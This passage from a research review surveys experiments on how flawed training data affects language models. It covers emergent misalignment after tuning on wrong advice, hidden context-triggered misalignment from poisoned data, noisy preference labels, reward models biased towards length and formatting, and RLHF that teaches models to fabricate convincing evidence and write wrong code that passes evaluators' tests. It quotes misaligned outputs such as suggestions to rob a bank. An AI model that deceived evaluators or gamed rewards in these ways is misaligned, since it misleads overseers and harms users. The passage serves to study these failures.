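Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the experiment from code to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, for example telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot. A subtly wrong answer to our potassium question might recommend 40 mmol by mouth and add that kidney function doesn't affect the dose.

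The researchers tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training field. In one prompt the user needs money quickly, and in another the user asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

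Copies tuned on correct answers stayed safe, while those tuned on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree whichever field the answers covered. The copy tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as ways to get cash quickly.

Tuning on subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than tuning on obviously wrong ones. This is worrying, since reviewers are most likely to miss subtle errors. But the difference may come from the grading. Models tuned on obviously wrong answers were more likely to give absurd or satirical replies, which the grader classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

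Safety training made little difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. The effect also occurs in models not made by OpenAI. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

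### The persona explanation

Why should bad advice about cars make a model recommend bank robbery? Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the characters, or personas, that a model learns to imitate:

1. In pre-training, the model reads text by and about all sorts of people. To predict it well, the model has to represent what kind of person is speaking, including reckless and malicious people.
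2. In tuning, the model meets thousands of bad answers. They are improbable coming from a helpful assistant, so the loss is high.
3. Strengthening a persona that would give such answers makes them all more probable at once, so training moves the model in that direction.
4. The persona has other habits besides giving bad advice about cars, and these appear when a user asks about something else.

To look for such personas, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, in this case 2.1 million of them. They looked for features that became more active after tuning on wrong answers, then turned them up or down. The one with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and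 turning it down made the misaligned copies behave better. Several other features in the top ten were related to sarcasm.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. The model became misaligned although nobody had shown it a bad answer to copy, and it sometimes referred to a character such as a "bad boy" in its written reasoning.

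Betley and colleagues had already found that the same insecure code did little harm when the users in the training data requested it for teaching. This fits the persona account, because a helpful assistant would also write insecure code for a security class.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the persona exists before a model is trained on bad advice. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same text twice, once with a note that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with a note that the speaker was cautious. Because only the note changed, any difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. In four unrelated fields, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

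Nadaf then blocked those directions while tuning the model on bad advice. The rate of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the block and 27.5% when Nadaf blocked the same number of random directions. Adding the directions to the original model, without any tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction produced no misaligned answers.

This is strong evidence that the directions can cause misalignment, but what they represent is less clear. With the directions blocked, the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. The experiment used only one model, and that model didn't reproduce the finding about teaching. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after tuning on the teaching version.

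There is also evidence against a single persona behind all cases. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, one tuned on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the code model's misalignment direction from the medical model made the medical model worse. The paper also reports that recasting requests for advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, sharply reduced misalignment even though the content of the training data stayed the same. The persona account is probably broadly right for bad advice, but which persona a model adopts, and how strongly, seems to depend partly on details that have little to do with how wrong the data is.

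### How much wrong data it takes

Developers would not knowingly train a model on wrong answers alone, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health-advice answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only at 75%, and even then it was mild.

The toxic persona feature became clearly more active much sooner, when only 5% of the health or code data was bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Monitoring the feature could have warned a developer before any harmful answer appeared.

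In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) looked for the threshold at which wrong data harms a model in code, finance, health and law. (This is not the Ouyang who led OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions.) They tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers, with 10% to 90% of them wrong. They conclude that even 10% wrong data causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. But according to their abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data badly damages performance but not moral alignment, and according to their results section, it has no significant effect on either.

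The paper's tables mostly support its results section. In code, 3% of answers were poor or dangerous when 10% of the training data was wrong and 5% when 25% was wrong, compared with 4% for the untuned model. In finance, the tuned models gave no harmful answers to general moral questions until more than half the data was wrong. When 90% was wrong, 22.5% of answers were harmful if the errors were obvious and 38.9% if they were subtle.

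The number of excellent answers to finance questions did fall steeply, from 89 for the untuned model to 16 for the model tuned on 10% obviously wrong data. However, the model tuned on 50% obviously wrong data gave 17, so the wrong answers can hardly have caused the drop. The likelier cause is the tuning itself, perhaps because the training answers were plainer than GPT-4o's own. Comparison with a model tuned on entirely correct answers would have settled the matter, but the researchers didn't train one.

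There are other reasons for caution. The paper prints the finance table on moral alignment a second time in place of the health table. It credits the labelling of the data to three experts in one place and to OpenAI in another. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor that would benefit if developers believed that small errors are disastrous.

These experiments don't establish a single safe percentage of wrong advice, because the threshold varies with the field, the type of error, and how researchers test the model.

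### Hidden damage and repair

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that measured misalignment can depend heavily on the test prompts. They tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of answers were misaligned, and some misalignment appeared with as little as 5%.

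In another experiment, the researchers tuned GPT-4o on recipes. One in five was for a fish dish and included a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

This pattern is a particular concern for expert data, because experts write about their own subjects. If all the bad answers in a dataset came from the few people who wrote about children's medicine, a general safety test might not reveal the problem. Honest errors may not have the same effect, since the poison in the recipes was deliberate.

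Correct data can undo most of the damage. Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that they had tuned on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer. (That is 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing misalignment to 0.5%, but a model retrained on it was more likely to keep writing insecure code than one retrained on secure programs. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

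Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair the misalignment with up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. It almost vanished on the standard questions, but with the Python instruction the rate was still 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had not been trained on the insecure code. This small amount remained after about 70 times as many examples as the OpenAI team had used.

Since a little data at the end of training can have such a large effect, Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data they use last. Tuning comes after pre-training, so this is a good reason to pay for reviews of annotators' work.

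### Which examples do the damage

Some wrong answers harm a model far more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI measured this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using OpenAI's wrong answers about careers, education and cars. They estimated the influence of each training example with a standard formula:

$$\text{influence of example } m = -\nabla_\theta\phi^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_m$$

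Here φ measures how strongly the model favours misaligned answers, and its gradient, ∇φ, is the direction in which changing the parameters θ would increase φ fastest. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction that would increase the loss on example *m* fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves in each direction, which limits how far one example can shift the parameters. An example has a high influence if learning it moves the model towards misaligned answers.

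The formula gives only an estimate, so the researchers tested it by retraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on selected examples. A model tuned on all the wrong career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to nearly 55%.

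The contrast was greater when they kept only 5% of the data, about 295 examples. Models tuned on one selection gave up to 60% misaligned answers, and those tuned on another gave only 20%. Even a random 5% did about as much harm as the full set. In the OpenAI experiment, 300 bad answers among 5,700 good ones produced no measurable misalignment. The two experiments used different models and fields, but the share of bad answers seems to matter more than their number.

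Paulo and colleagues published the ten career answers with the highest influence scores and the ten with the lowest. The low-scoring answers look much more like the work of a mediocre annotator than the high-scoring ones do. In one high-scoring answer, someone returning after a career break is told to claim to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In another, the advice is to avoid all courses, post on social media at random and hope for the best. In one of the low-scoring answers, an engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course and gets a recommendation for beginners.

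That impression is based on 20 examples, and the researchers have no convincing explanation. A model judge rated the answers for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities. The influential answers tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but selecting data by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did.

An example's influence also varies from model to model. On the career and education data, ranking the examples by influence gave nearly unrelated or even opposite orders for some pairs of models. A developer therefore can't rely on a list of harmful examples drawn up for a different model.

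### Honest mistakes

Researchers produced all the wrong advice in these experiments by telling a model to give wrong answers, so one reckless character would fit every answer in the set. By contrast, a doctor who misremembers a dose usually gets the next question right. Audits have found high error rates in some expert-written tests, so a real dataset could well contain 25% wrong answers, but a mixture of slips and omissions isn't evidence of a malicious writer. Even a shared error, such as an outdated rule about magnesium, could come from a conscientious doctor.

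Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, provide some support for this distinction. They tried to predict, before training, whether a dataset would make a model worse in ways such as deception or flattery. In their system, a language model read the data and scored how coherently and deliberately it pushed towards each kind of misbehaviour, rather than containing scattered faults. The predictions relied mostly on the highest of these scores. Given one case where the behaviour got worse and one where it didn't, the system rated the first as riskier 80% of the time. This suggests that coherent corruption is a useful warning sign, but the researchers had planted most of the bad behaviour in the datasets, so the result doesn't show that honest errors are safe.

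They also used the system to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations for tuning. Models tuned on the remaining examples usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment. In open conversations, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

Wang and colleagues describe a more direct test in an appendix. They tuned GPT-4o on mistakes people had made naturally: 6,000 insecure functions from real software projects and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. For comparison, they used secure functions and good answers, also written by people. Within 5 to 10 training steps, the models began to give some misaligned answers, but many other answers were garbled. The good data had nearly the same effect as the bad. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active.

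The odd answers were also less sinister. One model, tuned on harmless Python functions, suggested keeping a neighbour off the lawn with a "no trespassing" sign and, if that failed, urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance.

The cause may be that human writing differs from the model's own. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the datasets, often with changes a reader would hardly notice, the models tuned on them produced less garbled text and were less misaligned. Paraphrasing human solutions had a similar benefit in the experiments on mathematical reasoning.

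The appendix doesn't rule out emergent misalignment from human mistakes, and Wang and colleagues think clearly malicious data is more likely to cause it. The appendix also identifies a different risk in good data. The version of GPT-4o without safety training already sometimes recommended suicide to people who asked for help with ordinary problems, and tuning it on harmless human answers made such responses more common.

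## Experiments on preference labels

If annotators cannot call a tie, the only possible error in a preference label is choosing the worse answer. Researchers can therefore imitate careless annotators by reversing some of the labels in a dataset, and then train a model on the result.

### How much random error training can stand

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested the effect of wrong labels at Google in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They needed a correct label for every comparison, so they treated the preferences of a large reward model, trained on human labels, as correct. A small language model wrote pairs of answers for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully to users. The researchers labelled the pairs with the reward model, made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong, and trained the small model on them with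 DPO. They then measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained one's.

The harm grew slowly at first and then quickly. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model won more than half the time. Training made the model worse only when the labels were completely random.

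Simple arithmetic predicts much the same shape. With 10% of the labels reversed, correct labels lead wrong ones by 80 percentage points (90 to 10). The lead falls to 60 points with 20% reversed, 40 with 30% and 20 with 40%. The number of labels needed to detect a lead is roughly proportional to the inverse square of that lead. Going from 10% to 20% reversed therefore multiplies the number needed by about 1.8, while going from 30% to 40% multiplies it by four.

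Many real projects probably fall on the flatter part of this curve. Any two physicians in *ClinAlign* agreed about 70% of the time. If all their disagreements came from independent mistakes, each physician would be wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong about 9% of the time. Gao and colleagues cite an error rate of 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on one dataset. A developer therefore gains more from reducing errors in a very noisy dataset than in a fairly clean one.

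The researchers tried three kinds of labelling error. In one, every label was equally likely to be wrong. In the other two, mistakes fell mostly on pairs of answers similar in quality, as they presumably do with real annotators. All three kinds did about the same harm at the same error rate. But none of them consistently favoured one type of answer, such as longer ones, and in theory it is errors with such a bias that can reverse a reward model's ranking.

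Gao and colleagues also looked for remedies. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Discarding pairs with close scores helped with the two kinds of label error that fall on such pairs. Keeping only pairs where the better answer had at least an 80% chance of winning removed over half the data but still raised win rates. When every label was equally likely to be wrong, this filter didn't help because it removed good and bad labels alike.

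However, the researchers measured closeness with the same reward model that determined which labels were correct. A developer who had such a model could use it to correct the labels. In practice, the developer would have to estimate which pairs are close, and the benefit would presumably be smaller. For mistakes spread evenly over the data, a method like *REALM*, which compares annotators with one another, looks more promising than one that compares answers.

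### Thousands of qualified annotators

Another way to get better labels is to hire better-qualified people. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA describe a public collection of 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on it. The two vendors that recruited them, Scale AI and Translated, required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for questions in 13 languages other than English. Nearly half the comparisons were general and had no such requirement.

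Three to five people independently scored each comparison and gave a short reason. The six possible scores ranged from −3, if the first answer was much better, to +3, if the second was. They could search the web but not use language models. The guidelines required them to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, which would have excluded our potassium question. The collection therefore offers no evidence on those professions, where expert judgement costs the most.

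The researchers then removed any comparison in which even one annotator had found neither answer valid. For the rest, they kept the three scores that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if even those three differed by more than two points. If five engineers gave −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, for example, they would keep the last three, whose average rounds to 2. The two engineers who clearly preferred the other answer would have no influence on the reward model.

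Agreement was very high after filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones, of 0.897 for code, 0.894 for science, 0.896 for general questions and 0.857 for other languages. The filter could account for most of this. If three annotators picked their scores at random, about 28% of comparisons would pass, and weighted kappa on those would be around 0.8. The figures therefore can't be compared with the kappa of about 0.4 for physicians in *ClinAlign*, where no disagreements had been removed. They also don't show that graduates agree with each other more than generalists do, since the general questions scored just as high.

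A better test of the labels is how well a reward model performs after training on them. Wang and colleagues trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different parts of the collection. They then tested each copy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two sets of paired answers in which one answer in each pair is known to be better.

| Labels used for training | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
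|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Other languages only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier NVIDIA collection | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |

Fewer than 5,000 comparisons labelled by science graduates produced about as good a reward model as nearly 19,000 general ones. Better labels could explain this, but so could the difference in questions. The earlier collection, which had no specialist groups, also did about as well with 9,125 comparisons. To isolate the effect of a degree, the researchers would have had to get graduates and generalists to label the same comparisons, then train a reward model on each set of labels.

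Oddly, the reward model trained on the engineers' labels scored 65.5% on the coding questions in RM-Bench, below the 68.5% of the model trained on the science graduates' labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that their instructions were responsible. They had told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but both tests measure only whether the code works. If so, the engineers did their job well, but their labels were a poor fit for these tests.

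### Fewer than 20 people and 40 million comparisons

People don't have to label everything. A developer can use models for most comparisons and save human effort for those where it adds most, which is the idea that MultiPref's creators set out to study. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, applied a version of it to 40 million comparisons from public datasets. At the company Skywork AI, they repeated the following cycle eight times:

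1. Language models describe each comparison, including what the user wants and how to decide between the answers.
2. Annotators check the descriptions for a sample of comparisons and label them under a strict protocol.
3. The researchers train a reward model on labels from AI and test it on the human labels.
4. For each human-labelled comparison, a search program fetches similar ones from the unchecked pool. It fetches eight if the reward model got the comparison wrong, and fewer if the model was right and confident. At 90% confidence, it fetches one.
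5. Several language models label the new comparisons, with similar human-labelled ones in the prompt as examples.

The first stage produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, reward models and language models checked the remaining millions without human involvement. The two stages together kept 26 million comparisons.

Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, did all the human work. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents each. The annotators weren't specialists, and Liu and colleagues found that language models were more reliable than they were on mathematics and code, where the annotators could not always tell which answer was right.

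The human checks seem to have made the rest of the data much more useful. In a trial with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve the researchers' initial reward model. With checked comparisons, scores kept rising as the data grew. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8% on seven tests, while the best earlier public model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

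Liu and colleagues also took the 14 million comparisons they had rejected, reversed the labels and put them back, which raised the average further, to 88.6%. This suggests that the rejected labels were wrong more often than right, though the researchers did not inspect them closely enough to be sure. Language models had labelled much of the public data, so the trial shows that adding more unchecked AI labels is unhelpful, but not that the same is true of unchecked human labels.

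To find out what made the human checks useful, the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the same annotators labelled three similar samples under different conditions. They then measured how much each set of labels improved a reward model that started at 71.0%.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| The AI-written description and guideline as well | 1.1 points |
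| The full protocol, with web search and language models | 3.2 points |

The samples alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain in the first row may be due to chance. In a related comparison, filtering the data with language models alone added 0.1 points. People given only the answers therefore helped little more than the models did, and most of their benefit came once they had guidance and a way to check facts. Experts would already know some of that guidance, so the gain in the first row might be larger for them, but nobody has tested this.

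Liu and colleagues also relabelled the human-checked sample by several methods. On questions with a fairly objective answer, language models alone matched the existing labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and language models given similar human-labelled examples in the prompt 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%, in the same order. The 93% figure may partly reflect shared mistakes, because the people who made the existing labels had also consulted language models.

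### Length and formatting

An annotator can also prefer an answer for a bad reason. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite studies from 2023 in which people tended to approve flawed answers that sounded assertive, flattered the user or were long. In another study they cite, a language model trained against a reward model built from Stack Exchange upvotes learned to write longer and worse answers.

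A reward model can easily learn to favour longer answers because they are often better. A longer answer about potassium, for example, is more likely to mention kidney function and magnesium, so careful doctors will often choose it. The model can therefore score well by favouring length without learning any medicine, but it fails when the longer answer recommends an unnecessary drip.

RM-Bench tests whether style affects a reward model's choices by presenting the same content in different styles. Wang and colleagues found that their reward model for general, science and code questions picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when the wrong answer was longer, and to 54.9% when the wrong answer also had headings, bold type and lists, close to the 50% expected by chance. The accuracy of the reward model trained on other languages fell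 much less, with scores of 84.7%, 78.3% and 76.7% in the same three conditions.

Professional experience did not obviously make the reward models less sensitive to style. Of all the models from the collection, the one trained only on the engineers' labels was the most affected. It chose correctly 94.0% of the time when the right answer had the more impressive style, and 52.2% when the wrong answer did. The model trained on science graduates' labels scored 90.6% and 70.1%, and the one trained on general labels 90.4% and 67.5%. The instruction to reward comments and good style may again explain the engineers' result. It is harder to explain why the multilingual model was less affected, since its labels came from a different vendor, covered different questions and were written by annotators who gave fewer extreme scores.

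Checking labels more carefully seems to help. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the better style, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 86.5%, against 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues mention a possible reason. In early experiments that they did not pursue, reward models trained on a mix of comparisons with opposite preferences tended to learn features such as text format. This makes sense, because if half the doctors favour caution and half favour warmth, their labels cancel out on both, and the model is left to learn any other preferences they share, such as a mild liking for tidy lists. Disagreement that looks random could therefore give a reward model a consistent bias.

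### Convincing wrong answers

RLHF can make these weaknesses worse, because it trains a model to find whatever raises its score. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to fool people, using two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve assigned problems.

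Thirty-five people judged the arguments, with three minutes for each. They were native English speakers with experience of this kind of reading, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten computing or electronics students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

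RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of their answers. The clearest measure covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
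| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

When it defended wrong answers about stories, the trained model made up more believable evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. For programming problems, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem, because the students in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests. After training, the model's code was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

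Wen and colleagues didn't vary expertise or time, so their experiment doesn't show whether more of either would have reduced the effect. They also rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, and the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This supports the view that the harm came from flaws in the reward and gives developers a reason to pay for accurate labels.

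However, the result about stories may be due in large part to how the researchers set up the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only the opening of each story, and in more than 86% of cases the opening didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded.

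Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. With the original set-up, they too saw accuracy fall as the reward rose. They then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and asked for the reasoning before the answer, and accuracy rose to over 70%. When they cut the stories short again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

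They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment. Training in that experiment truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left out the stories deliberately, because real annotators often have no time to check a long source.

RLHF doesn't always teach a model to mislead, but it is much more likely to when the reward comes from someone who can't check the answer. This can happen even when that person is a specialist. A doctor who has to judge a recommendation for potassium without seeing the patient's blood results can only reward the answer that sounds most like good medicine, and more time or training wouldn't help her much without those results.

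### Unclear questions

The experiments so far kept the questions fixed and varied the answers or labels. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) looks at the questions instead, and argues that a vague or incomplete question makes a comparison less useful before anyone labels it. Few of the answers will be good, so the winning answer is a poor example for the model to learn from. Many will be very bad, and the model also learns little from a very bad losing answer, because it soon learns to rank a sensible answer above nonsense and DPO then adjusts it very little.

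The researchers took 32,000 questions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and had the model they were training answer each one twice. If a reward model gave either answer a low score, GPT-4o rated the question on criteria such as clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it. GPT-4o then rewrote the question to fix the faults, and the model being trained answered again, for up to three rounds. The score threshold was high enough that most of the questions must have been rewritten. The reward model then labelled the final pairs of answers.

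With DPO, the new questions raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 39.7% to 47.8%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 35.6% to 43.4%. With a different training method, the gains were 0.6 and 4.7 points. MT-Bench has only 80 two-part questions, so a gain of eight points amounts to about a dozen answers, but win rates on two other tests also rose in every case.

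Rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain. The Llama model's win rate fell to 33.8% when Lee and colleagues only paraphrased the questions, and to 34.1% when they removed the weak questions. Results were less consistent when the model generated new training data during training. One version gained 5.3 points on MT-Bench, while another gained nothing on MT-Bench and lost 2.7 points on a second test.

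No human labelled anything in this experiment, so it applies only indirectly to expert annotation. The result is consistent with the audit of HealthBench, in which physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when a question was ambiguous or left something out. Clearer questions might give human annotators better answers to compare and help them agree more often about which is best. Rewriting a question with AI also costs only a quarter of a cent, far less than hiring more doctors.

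Rewriting questions carries two risks. When people checked the rewritten questions, 88.4% still had the same basic purpose, but the rest had become different questions. Real users will also go on asking vague questions, and if a developer tidies up every question in the training data, the data will contain no examples of noticing that the kidney function is missing and asking about it.

### When a more accurate reward model trains a worse model

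Most of these experiments measure how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. But users see the language model trained with it, and that model doesn't always improve when the reward model does.

Wang and colleagues used three of their reward models, including an older NVIDIA one as a baseline, to train the same Llama model with reinforcement learning. They used an automatic judge to test the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from real users.

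| Reward model used in training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Trained model's score on Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Older baseline | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |
| Other languages only | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| General, science and code | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |

The multilingual reward model was more accurate than the baseline on both tests, by nearly 12 points on RM-Bench. But the language model trained with it scored 11 points lower on one test of behaviour than the model trained with the baseline, and it also did worse on the other two.

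One possible explanation is the choice of prompts. Each language model was trained on prompts from its own reward model's training data, so the multilingual one had less training on the kind of request in Arena Hard. Another is that the automatic judges may be influenced by style. When the better answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one, the baseline and the English reward model both picked it about 92% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the multilingual one. If the automatic judges also prefer such answers, they would favour models trained to produce them, and the multilingual reward model may have led to better answers than its score suggests. Human judges who checked the facts could have settled this.

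High accuracy can be misleading. RewardBench was the standard test of reward models for some time, but Liu and colleagues found that gains beyond about 80% didn't reliably carry over to newer tests. Wang and colleagues point out that in its mathematics questions, the right answers came in a box and the wrong ones under a heading, so a reward model could pass by recognising the box.

A reward can predict human judgement well and still be bad to train on. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward for programs based on two simple tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The two tests were the better reward by the usual standard of agreement with people, but training on them taught the model to write wrong programs that people believed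 were correct. A developer who wants to know whether experts are worth their higher price has to train a language model on each group's labels and check whether its answers are right.

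## Experiments on rubrics and step labels

Step labels and rubrics record more of an annotator's reasons than preference labels do, so they should make it harder for an answer that only looks good to score well. Experiments support this for step labels in mathematics. The results for rubrics are more mixed, because a model can meet every criterion and still give a worse answer.

### What step labels added in mathematics

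OpenAI published PRM800K, its collection of step labels, in 2023. Lightman and colleagues trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether each solution's final answer was right, a check a computer can do. A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 difficult test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The model trained on final answers did only slightly better than taking the most common answer.

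They repeated the comparison, with 100 solutions to choose from, on recent questions from AP exams, which are for American high-school students, and AMC mathematics competitions.

| Exam | Most common answer | Reward model trained on final answers | Reward model trained on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
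| AMC | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All 234 questions | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

However, the two reward models had learned from different solutions. The one trained on final answers saw about ten times as many, while annotators had marked steps mainly in solutions chosen for being misleading. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller reward models. Their large step-trained model replaced the human annotators and labelled the same solutions in different ways. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Labelling the most convincing wrong solutions was also about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

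Step labels probably work better because they show where a solution went wrong. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so a wrong final answer is weak evidence about any particular step. In PRM800K, 14% of the solutions ended correctly, but 73% of the steps were correct.

The advantage of step labels seems to depend on having many of them. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to school problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. The study found similar accuracy with step labels and final answers. Lightman and colleagues found the same in their own data when they compared a few step labels with many final answers.

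In 2023 they wrote that there was no simple way to automate step labels. Math-Shepherd, a method published the same year, did roughly that. As *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, such methods have a model continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If eight of ten continuations succeed from one step and only one of ten from the next, the second step probably contains a mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) justified automation on the grounds that hiring experts to mark steps is hard to scale. *LeanPRM* (2026) based labels for written proofs on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

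Sampled continuations show whether a model can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is true. In our potassium example, a model continuing from the false line about magnesium would still recommend 40 mmol by mouth, so the method would pass a mistake that a doctor would catch. The method also needs a final answer that a computer can check, and most medical or legal advice has none.

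### From criteria to a score

Rubrics are meant for such advice. The usual formula is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}$$

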